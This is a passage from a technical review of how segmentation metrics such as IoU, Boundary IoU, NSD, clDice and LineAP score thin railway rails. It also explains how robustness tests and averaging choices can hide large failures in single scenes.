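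*SPiXSeg* (2026) measures such a ceiling for a system that divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and uses a multimodal language model to pick the patches belonging to a described object. A perfect choice of patches would reach a pooled IoU of 88.9%, so the patches alone lower the score by 11.1 points. The model's errors lower it by another 7.0 points, including 3.9 for wrong or missed objects and 2.2 for missing or extra pieces of the right object. These figures are for everyday objects, and the ceiling would probably be lower for something as thin as a rail.

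### A real failure of recognition

Sometimes the model doesn't recognise the object at all. *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) gives an example from 3D point clouds rather than photographs. The IoU for buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a track, was 93.86% on the validation data. On the test data it was 0.53% for the baseline model and at most 0.81% for two modified versions. The paper attributes the drop to the training and validation scenes being too similar, so the models had adapted to those scenes and couldn't handle the sparser test data.

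Slightly misplaced boundaries can't explain this fall, because buffer stops are compact and almost no overlap was left. The baseline model still scored 81% on tracks. Its average over all eight classes was 64.6%, but would have been 73.7% without buffer stops.

A comparable failure on rails would be a model assigning a rail probability of 0.03 to a siding that contains 40% of the rail pixels. The IoU would be 0.60, and no sensible change to the threshold or the reference would recover the siding.

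### Telling measurement effects from failures

These checks take a low-scoring scene apart, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Check the inputs.** Compare the number of reference pixels, the image size used for scoring and the rule for absent classes with those of the better-scoring scene.
2. **Draw an error map**, with false positives in one colour and false negatives in another. A shifted rail has a strip of each colour on opposite sides. A rail that is too thick has false positives on both sides. Where a stretch is missing, false negatives fill the full width, and an invented rail is a patch of false positives away from the reference.
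3. **Separate shift from missing length.** Go along the reference rail row by row and note whether there is a predicted rail close by. The share of rows with a match is the length found, and the average sideways distance in those rows is the shift.
4. **Rescore with a tolerance.** Accept a predicted pixel if it lies within a pixel or two of the reference, and count a reference pixel as found if a predicted one is that close.
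5. **Lower the threshold slightly**, by the same amount in every scene, and see whether missing stretches return.
6. **Get a second annotation** of the scene, made without sight of the first. If the two annotators differ by as much as the model differs from either, the low score is weak evidence against the model.

Here are the results for two 4 × 500 rails that both score 0.60:

| Check | Whole rail one pixel to the side | 200 rows missing |
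|---|---|---|
| Length found | 100% | 60% |
| Average shift where found | 1 pixel | 0 pixels |
| IoU with a one-pixel tolerance | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tolerance has to be small for this purpose. Bätz and colleagues allow a tenth of the track's width, or about 158 mm, when they match predicted lines to reference lines. Their limit in pixels shrinks with distance from the camera, so it covers roughly the same distance on the ground everywhere except in the far background, where a minimum applies. Where the track is 200 pixels wide, the limit is 20 pixels, more than twice the width of a rail head. That may be fine for finding where a track runs, but a mask lying entirely beside the rail would pass.

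Scoring only the pixels near the reference boundary is also risky because it ignores errors elsewhere. *Boundary IoU* (2021) describes this weakness in an older measure, Trimap IoU. If a model predicted a rail in open grass, far from any real one, the score wouldn't change.

When a scene has several faults, an evaluator can correct them one at a time and measure how much the score rises. *SPiXSeg* uses this method to divide its lost IoU among the faults. The gain from each correction depends on the order. Suppose a prediction of a 4 × 500 pixel rail misses a quarter of the length and places the rest one pixel to the side, for an IoU of 0.47. Correcting the shift gains 0.28 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second. Restoring the missing length gains 0.13 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second. Trying both orders gives a range for each fault, which avoids the false precision of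 a single figure.

Some results reflect both the scoring method and the limits of the system, such as a distant track just below the threshold or a rail blurred by a coarse grid. Whether they count as failures depends on what the train uses the mask for.

### Tests that change the image and keep the mask

When two different scenes get different scores, any of the six causes could contribute. A controlled test removes several of them by altering a single scene and scoring both versions against the same reference. The number of rail pixels, the annotator's errors and the scoring rule then stay the same, so any change in IoU must come from a change in the prediction. The paired change is the IoU after the alteration minus the IoU before it.

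*ROSE-SAM3* (2026) shows what such a test needs. It applies noise, fog, motion blur and other changes to aerial and satellite images. Each altered image stays aligned pixel by pixel with the original, and the reference mask is unchanged. One change shrinks the image and enlarges it again to test the effect of lost resolution. The random noise for each image is fixed, so every model gets the same altered version.

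**Edited objects.** Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, used an image generator to change the colour or material of objects, or the weather or style of whole photographs. They tested 13 models on edited versions of two datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff. To measure the generator's own effect, they also had it reproduce each photograph without any edit. These are the mean IoUs, averaged over all 13 models:

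| Version of the images | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Reproduced without edits | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| Colour changed | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| Material changed | 60.0% | 39.2% |
| Weather changed | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| Style changed | 76.2% | 35.6% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material, which holds on Pascal VOC, where the average drop is 23 points, but not on COCO-Stuff. On COCO-Stuff, a change of style lowered the scores of all 13 models more than a change of material did, and a change of weather did so for 11 of them. In a separate test, shrinking or moving objects lowered scores by at most 3.5 points on average.

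The study's design makes it hard to apply these results to rails. For the changes of appearance, Yin and colleagues used only photographs in which the largest object fills more than 20% of the frame. They also excluded pixels from the scoring where a second segmentation model had unusually high or low losses. The excluded areas included object boundaries, which could be most of a rail. Reproducing the photographs lowered scores by only about a point on these large objects, but if the generator shifted a four-pixel-wide rail sideways by one pixel, a perfect prediction of the new image would lose 40 points. They report only averages, so the 23-point drop could mean that most photographs got somewhat worse or that a minority failed completely.

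In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) added simulated rain to the Cityscapes validation images at ten intensities and ran three existing models on the results. Their method uses estimates of depth and of where the ground is to draw reflections, puddles, fog and streaks. SegFormer's scores largely overlapped with its scores on real rain from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in bad weather. FastSeg and GCNet got worse much faster as the rain increased. When Tijink and colleagues added the effects one by one, reflections lowered the scores more than streaks and fog alone, and puddles lowered them slightly further.

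The size of such a drop depends heavily on the simulator. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) found in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* that segmentation performance fell by around 60% in their simulated bad weather. Tijink and colleagues tested the same rain method and got much lower scores than on real rain. They attributed the gap to unrealistically extreme streaks.

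None of the 19 Cityscapes classes that Tijink and colleagues scored is a rail, so the closest is the pole. GCNet, trained on clear weather, scored 0.57 on poles in Cityscapes and 0.21 in real rain. Its scores on roads were 0.98 and 0.59. The photographs in the two sets are different, so rain may not be the only reason for the drop. Tijink and colleagues also trained SegFormer on images with simulated rain. In real rain, its IoU weighted by class size then rose from 0.782 to 0.800. Its IoU rose by 0.105 on roads but fell by 0.056 on poles.

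This study comes closest to reporting results per scene. It shows the spread of mIoU over individual images and the mIoU for the whole dataset at each intensity. But it doesn't report how much each scene's score changed. If rain lowered one scene's mIoU from 0.8 to 0.5 and raised another's from 0.5 to 0.8, the spread would look the same as before.

**Damage to parts of the image.** Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, divided 500 Cityscapes images into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and altered about half of them at random. They tested 14 models and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the altered squares. These are three of the models at the highest severity:

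| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Snow: inside / outside | Noise: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet-X39 | 70.6% | 20.6% / 51.3% | 12.1% / 43.4% |
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 11.6% / 60.4% | 15.6% / 59.8% |
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 21.1% / 74.5% | 42.2% / 77.7% |

Outside the squares, on parts of the image that nobody had touched, PSPNet lost about 21 points because it uses the surroundings of a pixel to label it. SegFormer-B1 lost only 3 to 6 points there. Two frames that look identical around the rail can therefore give different rail masks because of glare or snow elsewhere in the picture. The table from Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues gives accuracy averaged over the dataset, not IoU or changes per scene, although they note that their method would also work with mIoU.

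There is some support for using artificial damage as a stand-in for real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for a large set of segmentation models and found a strong correlation between mean scores. This suggests that a model that does well on artificial damage will also do well in real bad weather, but not that the same scenes will fail in both.

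No research preprint seems to report how the IoU of rails changes scene by scene when images are altered. Valach and Gruber simulated rain, fog, snow and sun flare, but to add training data, not to test a model. *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* breaks down its track scores by distance from the sensor, which shows how scores vary for faraway rails but not which scenes failed. A basic test wouldn't require new photographs or annotations. An evaluator could apply fixed alterations to RailSem19 images, score each image before and after against its existing mask, and publish the change for each one.

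## Measures that follow the position of a thin object

A predicted mask of a four-pixel-wide rail has an IoU of 0.60 if it is shifted sideways by one pixel, and also if it misses 40% of the rail's length. A better measure for rails would show how far the predicted rail lies from the real one, how much of the real rail the model detected, and how much of the predicted rail does not exist. Researchers in medicine, mapping and rail transport have proposed several measures that do at least part of this.

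### From pixels to millimetres

Where a standard track, about 1.58 m wide, spans 88 pixels, each pixel covers about 18 mm and each rail head, 72.5 mm wide, spans about four pixels. The one-pixel shift that produces the 0.60 score may therefore be an error of only about 18 mm on the ground.

| Track width in the image | One pixel on the ground | Width of a rail head | IoU after a 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
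| 200 pixels | 8 mm | 9.2 pixels | 0.80 |
| 88 pixels | 18 mm | 4.0 pixels | 0.60 |
| 40 pixels | 40 mm | 1.8 pixels | 0.29 |

The strip formula also works in millimetres. A shift of 18 mm, a quarter of the rail head's width, gives an IoU of 0.60 at any distance from the camera, even where the shift is less than half a pixel. Once the shift reaches the full width of 73 mm, IoU is 0, so shifts of 10 cm and 2 m get the same score.

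Measures of distance keep increasing as two objects move apart, even after they no longer overlap. One such measure is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other. When Pang and Zhao shifted their three-pixel-wide strips by one, three and six pixels, the Hausdorff distance equalled the shift each time.

### Boundary IoU

In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues address the opposite problem, that ordinary IoU penalizes boundary errors too little in large objects. They compared outlines that two annotators had drawn independently. The two outlines of a fridge differed about as much along the edge as the two outlines of a wing, but their IoU was 0.97 for the fridge, which covered more than 100 times the area, and 0.81 for the wing.

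Reducing reference masks to 28 × 28 pixels and enlarging them again spoils the outlines of large objects but hardly changes small ones. When these masks were scored against the originals, average precision based on ordinary IoU was 98.9 for small objects and still 95.0 for large ones. With the boundary-based version, it was 98.9 for small objects and 73.0 for large ones.

Boundary IoU keeps only the pixels of each mask that lie within d pixels of that mask's contour, then computes the IoU of the two remaining bands. Boundary IoU lowered the fridge's score to 0.87 and left the wing's at 0.81.

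As with the wing, Boundary IoU gives a rail the same score as ordinary IoU. Cheng and colleagues set the band width d to 2% of the image diagonal for everyday photographs and 0.5% for Cityscapes, which would be 44 or 11 pixels on a RailSem19 image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. Even an 11-pixel band covers every pixel of an object up to 22 pixels wide, so both errors on the four-pixel rail still score 0.60. Cheng and colleagues intended this, because they didn't want to penalise small objects more heavily than IoU does.

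A narrower band makes this problem worse. With a one-pixel band, the shifted rail scores almost 0 because its edges no longer coincide with the reference edges, while the rail with 40% missing still scores 0.60. Boundary IoU is more useful for the space between the rails. If that space is 180 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift lowers IoU only to 0.99 but lowers Boundary IoU to about 0.83 with an 11-pixel band.

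### Normalized surface distance

Normalized surface distance (NSD) accepts small boundary errors up to a stated tolerance. It comes from radiotherapy planning, where doctors correct computer-drawn outlines of organs by hand. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (2018) introduced it under the name "surface DSC", to show how much of an outline needs correcting. For a tolerance τ, it is the share of the two boundaries that lies within τ of the other boundary:

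NSD = (reference boundary within τ of the prediction + predicted boundary within τ of the reference) / total length of both boundaries

With a tolerance of one pixel, the shifted rail has an NSD of 1.00. For the rail with 200 rows missing, the reference boundary is 1,008 pixels long and the predicted one 608, and about 606 pixels of each lie within tolerance, so the NSD is 1,212/1,616, or 0.75. NSD has the same form as the Dice score, which is also 0.75 for an IoU of 0.60, so the tolerance removes the penalty for the shift without reducing the penalty for the missing length.

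On thin objects, NSD can wrongly match the left edge of a predicted rail to the right edge of the real one. Suppose the prediction lies four pixels too far right, so that it touches the real rail without overlapping it. Half of each boundary then coincides with half of the other, so NSD is 0.50 although IoU is 0. A two-pixel shift is a smaller error but scores close to 0, because no long edge lies within the one-pixel tolerance of another. With a four-pixel tolerance, the four-pixel shift scores 1.00. Comparing centrelines instead of edges avoids these false matches.

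### Centreline Dice

Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, proposed such a measure for blood vessels, nerve cells and roads. They argue that a missing piece of vessel can look like a stroke or change a simulation of blood flow, whereas a slightly wrong radius does little harm. Software first thins each mask to a skeleton, a line one pixel wide along its middle. Two shares then enter the score:

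- **Precision** is the share of the predicted skeleton that lies inside the reference mask.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of the reference skeleton that lies inside the predicted mask.

clDice = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If a predicted rail is four pixels wide and sits one pixel to the side of the true rail, each mask's skeleton still lies inside the other mask, so clDice is 1.00. If the prediction is correctly placed but misses 40% of the rail's length, precision is 1.00 and sensitivity is 0.60, so clDice, their harmonic mean, is 0.75.

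clDice counts only skeleton pixels, so it hardly reacts to width. In *Centerline Boundary Dice Loss for Vascular Segmentation*, Shi, Hu and colleagues show two vessel masks of the wrong width that score 0.86 and 0.89 on Dice but 1.00 on clDice. A rail drawn at three times its true width would also have a clDice of 1.00.

*Seen but Not Connected* (2026) compares the effects of changing width and length on real anatomy by editing reference masks and scoring the copies against the originals. In 160 patients, thickening the coronary arteries by one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) lowered Dice by 41.2 points, although every branch kept its full length. Cutting the last 10 mm off every branch lowered Dice by 3.9 points, because the ends are thin and contain few voxels. The detected share of the tree's length didn't change after the thickening and fell by 10.9 points after the cut.

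False detections lower clDice according to their length, however thin they are. In scans of 49 patients' lungs, *Seen but Not Connected* adds thin false tubes totalling 2.0% of the reference volume, and clDice falls by 22.3 points. If a model detects a complete 4 × 500-pixel rail but adds a false line 500 pixels long and one pixel wide next to it, IoU is 0.80 and clDice is 0.67. This penalty is reasonable if the aim is to find where tracks run, but a few thin errors can dominate the score.

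clDice tolerates a shift of about half the object's width, which is very little on a distant rail. Shifting the four-pixel rail by two pixels puts one skeleton outside the other mask, and clDice drops from 1 to 0. On a two-pixel rail, a one-pixel shift is enough. *When Experts Disagree* (2025) describes the same problem in blood vessels, where an offset of one or two pixels is harmless for vessels wider than four pixels but can lower the score of thinner ones. To solve this, it replaces the second mask with a zone of fixed distance around the second centreline, and it tests distances from 0.5 to 6 pixels.

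A high clDice also doesn't mean that a rail is unbroken. Shit and colleagues prove that the two masks are connected in the same way if clDice is exactly 1 for both the object and the background, given some conditions on their shapes, but this guarantee doesn't hold for lower scores. A one-pixel gap in the 500-pixel rail still gives a clDice of 0.999. In *Limitations of clDice for Evaluating Pancreatic Duct Segmentation in CT* (2026), 54 of the 86 predictions with a Dice score above 0.85 had a different number of separate pieces from the reference, and 51 of those 54 also had a clDice above 0.85. The paper recommends also reporting a direct measure of connectivity, such as the number of pieces.

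### Offsets in centimetres

A railway engineer may prefer a distance to a score between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating Vision-Based On-Board Rail Track Detection*, by Ziegler, Mhasawade and colleagues, presents two such measures, developed at Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme for digitalising the railway. Both use the camera's calibration to convert the image into a view from above, on the assumption that the ground is flat, and then take the sideways gap between prediction and reference at set distances from the train. The rail position offset metric (RPOM) compares the outer edges of the rails, and the track centreline offset metric (TCOM) compares the line midway between them.

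For the shifted rail, RPOM is 18 mm. TCOM is also 18 mm if the other rail is off by the same amount in the same direction, but 0 if it is off by that amount in the opposite direction. On their own recordings, Ziegler and colleagues found that 95% of centreline offsets within 50 m of the train were at most 10 cm. The recordings cover only ten scenes in the Berlin area, so this accuracy may not carry over to other lines.

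The rail with 40% missing has an RPOM of 0 mm because the two measures cover only tracks present in both the prediction and the reference. For the same reason, a predicted track that isn't in the reference doesn't affect them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore add a chart of how far ahead the model detected the track in each frame. Without this chart, a model could improve its offsets by leaving out every stretch where its prediction was uncertain.

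They also computed IoU for the area between the rails under four training settings. For the train's own track, IoU stayed between 0.81 and 0.83, while the offsets showed clearer differences at long range. They conclude that IoU does not adequately measure the course of a track. For the neighbouring track on the right, however, IoU varied from 0.46 to 0.54. Offsets alone can't show whether the model missed more of that track under some settings, so IoU may have captured a difference that the offsets did not.

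### Metrics borrowed from roads, and LineAP

The view from above requires calibration data, which RailSem19 lacks. Bätz and colleagues use the track width as a scale instead. Before designing their own metric for RAIL-BENCH, they examined three that researchers had developed for roads:

- **TuSimple** compares predicted and reference lines at fixed heights in the image. It works for lines that run up the image but fails for horizontal ones, and it ignores predicted lines with no real line nearby.
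- **CULane** thickens both lines to a fixed width and computes their IoU. A line that zigzags within that width can score as well as a smooth one.
- **ChamferAP** samples points along both lines and averages the distance from each point to the other line. It accepts or rejects each predicted line as a whole.

Ziegler and colleagues object to CULane's usual line width, which can be 30 pixels. At that width, a line shifted sideways by 10 pixels still has an IoU of 0.50. Those 10 pixels cover 8 cm on the ground where the track is 200 pixels wide, and 40 cm where it is 40 pixels wide.

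Bätz and colleagues also point out that fixed pixel limits in general are much stricter near the camera than far away. They criticise all three metrics for testing both how well a model locates the rails and how well it groups the pieces into complete lines, because a partly correct line can then count as entirely wrong. If the prediction misses 40% of the rail at one end, the average distance is too large for ChamferAP to accept any of the line at a limit of 10% of the track width. At a limit of 50%, ChamferAP accepts the whole line as if nothing were missing.

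LineAP, their alternative, scores short pieces of line separately:

1. Measure the horizontal distance between the left and right rails at ten heights in the image, and fit a straight line to estimate the track width at every height.
2. Cut all reference and predicted lines into segments as long as 2% of the image width.
3. Set the distance limit for each reference segment to a percentage of the track width at that height, but never less than 5 pixels.
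4. Allow a match only if the centre of the reference segment is within this limit of the predicted segment and their directions differ by less than 10°.
5. Start with the most confident predictions and match segments one to one, making as many pairs as possible with the smallest total distance. Drawing the same rail twice therefore produces false positives.
6. Compute average precision, which summarises how many matches are correct as the evaluator admits less and less confident predictions.

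In an image 2,500 pixels wide, each segment is 50 pixels long, so the 500-pixel rail has ten segments. With the limit at 10% of an 88-pixel track, all ten segments of the shifted rail match and LineAP is 1.00. If 40% of the rail is missing, six of the ten match and LineAP is 0.60. The direction limit also rejects most of the zigzags that CULane accepts.

The 5-pixel minimum makes the strictest settings less strict than they appear. Where the track spans 88 pixels, 5 pixels equal 90 mm, which is more than 5% of the track width, so the 3% and 5% limits both become 5 pixels. Where the track spans 40 pixels, 5 pixels equal 198 mm, and the minimum also replaces the 7% and 10% limits. The 3% limit applies only where the track is at least 167 pixels wide.

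Here are the measures applied to three errors with an IoU of 0.60, including the complete rail with a false rail 333 pixels long in the grass:

| Measure | One-pixel shift | 40% of length missing | False rail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Boundary IoU, 11-pixel band | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NSD, 1-pixel tolerance | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| clDice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RPOM | 18 mm | 0 mm where found | 0 mm |
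| LineAP, 10% limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | about 0.6 to 1.0 |

The last cell gives a range because the score depends on the model's confidence in each rail. If the model is less confident about the false rail than about the real one, average precision stays at 1.00, because the whole real rail is counted before the false one. Otherwise, average precision is about 0.6. A train's software normally acts on every detection above a fixed confidence threshold, so an evaluator should also count the false segments above that threshold.

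NSD and clDice are both 0.75 for a missing stretch of rail and for an invented one. Separately reporting the two parts of clDice, precision and sensitivity, distinguishes these errors. The incomplete rail has a precision of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.60, while the false rail has a precision of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 1.00. Precision, sensitivity and an offset in millimetres together cover false rails, completeness and position.

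### Different measures, different winners

Bätz and colleagues tested three networks on 500 images. They trained each on RailSem19 and then fine-tuned it on RAIL-BENCH. For LineAP, ChamferAP and CULane, these are averages over five distance settings, and TuSimple is likewise an average over five:

| Fine-tuned model | LineAP | ChamferAP | CULane | TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINet | 50.2 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
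| YOLinO | 59.2 | 21.5 | 42.0 | 61.8 |
| CLRNet | 55.9 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 61.9 |

YOLinO scores highest of the three on LineAP and lowest on ChamferAP, where it is more than 13 points behind CLRNet. Bätz and colleagues attribute this to its design. YOLinO detects short segments and later joins them into lines, so it tends to place rails accurately but break them into pieces. The accurate pieces raise its LineAP, but ChamferAP counts many of them as failed lines. Malaisree and colleagues described a similar penalty for cracks predicted in several pieces.

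PINet scores highest on the TuSimple measure, but the three models' scores differ by less than a point. The differences may be small partly because the measure does not penalize false lines.

Both metrics can be valid despite the reversal, because applications have different needs. Software that checks whether a person is standing near a rail can work with accurate fragments, but software that follows the train's own track through a junction needs information about which fragments belong together. Bätz and colleagues publish both LineAP and ChamferAP for this reason, along with their average. CLRNet ranks first on the average, but the average is less informative than the separate scores because it combines two different abilities into one number.

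### Who chooses the tolerance

An evaluator can make a model look better than it is by choosing a loose tolerance. At LineAP's loosest limit, 20% of the track width or about 316 mm, a predicted rail can be more than four rail-head widths away from the real one and still count as correct.

IoU has a tolerance too, set by the width of the object. On RailSem19, that tolerance depends on the assumed width of the reference bands. Readers can at least see and question an explicit tolerance. *Segmenting France Across Four Centuries* (2025) adds one to IoU, expanding masks by a fixed margin to allow for small shifts of roads and rivers on maps.

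Measured disagreement between annotators can support the choice of tolerance or band width. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* bases the tolerance for each organ on how much three experienced oncologists differed when they outlined it. Cheng and colleagues chose their band so that the median Boundary IoU between two expert annotators was above 0.9. For railways, two people could outline the same rails, and their disagreement would show which errors are too small to measure. The largest acceptable error would still depend on what the train uses the result for.

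Reporting several tolerances reduces the influence of any one choice and gives clues about the type of error. These are the LineAP scores of the fine-tuned models at three limits, with the distances that apply near the camera:

| Fine-tuned model | 3% (47 mm) | 10% (158 mm) | 20% (316 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINet | 35.5 | 55.9 | 63.3 |
| YOLinO | 51.9 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| CLRNet | 49.4 | 58.5 | 62.5 |

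YOLinO leads at every tolerance, so its first place by LineAP doesn't depend on which one is used. PINet is 14 points behind CLRNet at the strictest tolerance and slightly ahead at the loosest, so PINet seems to find about as much rail as CLRNet but place it less accurately.

Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern, raising the three models' scores by about 7 points at the 3% limit but by only 1.5 to 3 points at the 20% limit. Part of what the models learned may be where on the rail head RAIL-BENCH draws its line, which Bätz and colleagues say may differ from RailSem19. If one dataset followed the middle of the head and the other its outer edge, the lines would be 36 mm apart, which alone would take up most of a 47 mm limit.

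### When programs disagree about the same metric

Two programs can also compute different values for a metric of the same name. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2024) compared 11 open-source tools on 80 pairs of masks from mammograms and 1,559 pairs from head and neck scans. On the mammograms, with a tolerance of 2 mm, the NSD from pymia was on average 18 to 19 percentage points higher than that from Google DeepMind's tool. For one pair, the difference was 51.6 points. The two tools agreed on the three-dimensional head and neck scans, so agreement on one type of data doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

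One cause was a programming error. Metrics Reloaded, the only tool that offered Boundary IoU, didn't account for pixel size. For mammograms with 0.07 mm pixels, it used a band 2 pixels wide instead of 2 mm (about 29 pixels). Its scores were on average 29 points lower than the reference values.

The tools' scores also differ because they place the boundary differently. Metrics Reloaded and MONAI use the outermost pixels of the mask, while Google DeepMind's tool uses positions between pixels. Suppose the four-pixel rail is two pixels out of place and the tolerance is one pixel. The right-hand column of the reference and the left-hand column of the prediction are then one pixel apart, so a tool that compares outermost pixels gives an NSD of about 0.50. A tool that measures between pixels finds the same edges two pixels apart and gives an NSD close to 0.

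*MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec) reduces such problems by converting each mask into a continuous outline before measuring distances. On a pixel grid only certain distances are possible, such as 1, 1.41 and 2 pixels, so NSD jumps whenever the tolerance reaches one of them. The jumps become small only when the tolerance is several pixels. That is wider than a distant rail, so evaluators can't avoid the problem just by raising the tolerance. *MeshMetrics* leaves out clDice because, according to Podobnik and Vrtovec, no robust method yet exists for computing the skeleton.

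These disagreements are a reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different tools. They matter less when one program scores all models with the same settings, though a quirk of the program could still favour one model's typical errors. An evaluator can look for such quirks by scoring a few artificial rail masks whose correct scores are known, such as one shifted by a pixel, one with a missing stretch and an empty one. Publishing the code, its version and the tolerance lets others repeat the check.

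## How an average hides large drops in single scenes

Suppose an evaluator scores a model on 200 scenes, then scores it again after adding simulated rain to every image. The IoU for rails stays the same in 196 scenes and falls by 0.50 in the other four. The average falls by 4 × 0.50 / 200, or 0.01, perhaps from 0.80 to 0.79. Few readers would worry about a drop that small, since Yin and colleagues measured about the same loss when an image generator reproduced photographs without editing them. But in one scene out of 50, a mask's score may have fallen from 0.85 to 0.35.

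The same mean change can come from very different results:

| What happens in the 200 scenes | Mean change | Median change | Largest drop | Scenes that lose 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lose 0.50, the rest stay the same | −0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| All lose 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20 lose 0.40, 60 gain 0.10, the rest stay the same | −0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 20 |

If no scene improves, the average loss limits how many scenes can have large drops. With a mean loss of 0.01, at most 2% of scenes can have lost 0.50 or more, and at most 5% can have lost 0.20 or more. This limit no longer holds when some scenes improve, as in the last row, because their gains offset losses in other scenes.

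Most published scores also average over pixels and over classes, and either step can shrink a loss further.

### Averaging over pixels

For scene number i, let I_i be the number of pixels in both masks and U_i the number in either. There are two common ways to combine n scenes:

Pooled IoU = (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n) / (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n)

Average per-scene IoU = (I_1/U_1 + I_2/U_2 + … + I_n/U_n) / n

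Pang and Zhao call these micro and macro IoU, and point out that the choice can change both scores and rankings. Here is an example with a station scene of 10,000 rail pixels and a single-track scene of 1,000. Both models miss some rail pixels but add no false ones:

| | Station | Single track | Pooled IoU | Average per-scene IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

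Model A has the best pooled IoU even though it misses four fifths of the single track. Pooled IoU is an average of the per-scene scores weighted by U_i, because I_i equals the scene's IoU times U_i. The station therefore gets 91% of the weight and the single track 9%.

Pooling can make the loss in the 200-scene example almost disappear. If the four affected scenes have 1,000 rail pixels each and the other 196 have 10,000 each, losing half the rail in those four scenes removes 2,000 of 1,964,000 pixels, and pooled IoU falls by 0.001. Pooling can also exaggerate the loss. If the four scenes had 40,000 rail pixels each, pooled IoU would fall by 0.038.

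PASCAL VOC pooled its pixel counts, and the practice continues. *ReSA* (2026), which studies models that segment an object after seeing an example image, adds up the intersections and unions of all tests for a class before dividing. It then averages over classes, predefined groups of classes, and datasets, so its headline figure is four steps removed from any single image.

Pooling does have advantages. A scene with few rail pixels can't change the score much, and the evaluator needs no special rule for scenes without rails, where false rails still lower the score. *Generalizable Multiscale Segmentation of Heterogeneous Map Collections* (2026) uses a compromise. It computes IoU for each map separately but weights each score by the number of reference pixels, so a map with one small house counts less than a map of a city. This changes little for thin or distant objects, because the weighted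 average equals pooled IoU when a model adds no false pixels, and Model A would still score higher.

### Trucks near and far

Wang and colleagues carried out the main study of these differences. They trained 15 networks from scratch, repeated each training three times and tested on 12 datasets of street scenes, everyday photographs and aerial images. Their clearest example is the truck class in Cityscapes, where a truck can fill much of the frame or cover only a small patch in the distance. These three models share the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image:

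| Model | Pooled IoU for trucks | Average per-scene IoU for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 84.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepLabV3 | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| UNet | 65.6% | 53.0% |

UNet is 16 points behind DeepLabV3 on pooled IoU but less than one point behind on per-scene IoU, about as much as a model's score varies from one training run to the next. Wang and colleagues explain that UNet uses only a limited area around each pixel, so it performs poorly on large trucks close to the camera, but it is good at finding small objects.

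Readers need both the pooled and the per-scene scores. The pooled scores alone would suggest that DeepLabV3 handles trucks well, although its average per-image score is 54%. UNet's weakness on nearby trucks, which a driver most needs to avoid, doesn't show in the per-scene scores.

Rankings over many classes and datasets are more stable. When Wang and colleagues averaged the ranks of their 15 models over ten datasets, pooled and per-scene mIoU gave nearly the same order. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding objects in satellite and aerial images from text descriptions, also reports highly consistent rankings under three ways of averaging, although all three average separate IoU scores and none pools the pixels. The choice between pooled and per-scene scores therefore seems to matter less for a general ranking than for a statement about one class, such as rails.

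An average over all pixels can make a model look more robust than it is. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retested models that other researchers had trained to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors. On altered PASCAL VOC images, the larger version of one model still labelled 70.6% of pixels correctly, down from 93.1% on unaltered images. A model that labelled every pixel as background would have done better, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in those images.

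For the smaller version of the same model, pooled mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, while per-scene mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. Halmosi and colleagues attribute the larger per-scene drop to object size. In their examples, small birds vanish from the predicted mask while much of a large bird remains. They recommend looking at the distribution of single-image scores as well as the averages.

### Averaging over classes

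Suppose the evaluator in the 200-scene example reports the mean over ten classes and only the rails get worse. In each of the four affected scenes, the 0.50 drop in rail IoU lowers mIoU by 0.05. The average over all 200 scenes falls by 0.001, which disappears when the evaluator rounds to the nearest percentage point.

The order of averaging also matters when some classes are missing from some images. An evaluator can average the classes within each image and then average the images, or average each class over its images and then average the classes. The first method gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, Wang and colleagues got 76.2% with the first method and 70.2% with the second, from the same per-scene scores. Anyone comparing per-scene mIoU between papers needs to know each paper's averaging order and its rule for absent classes.

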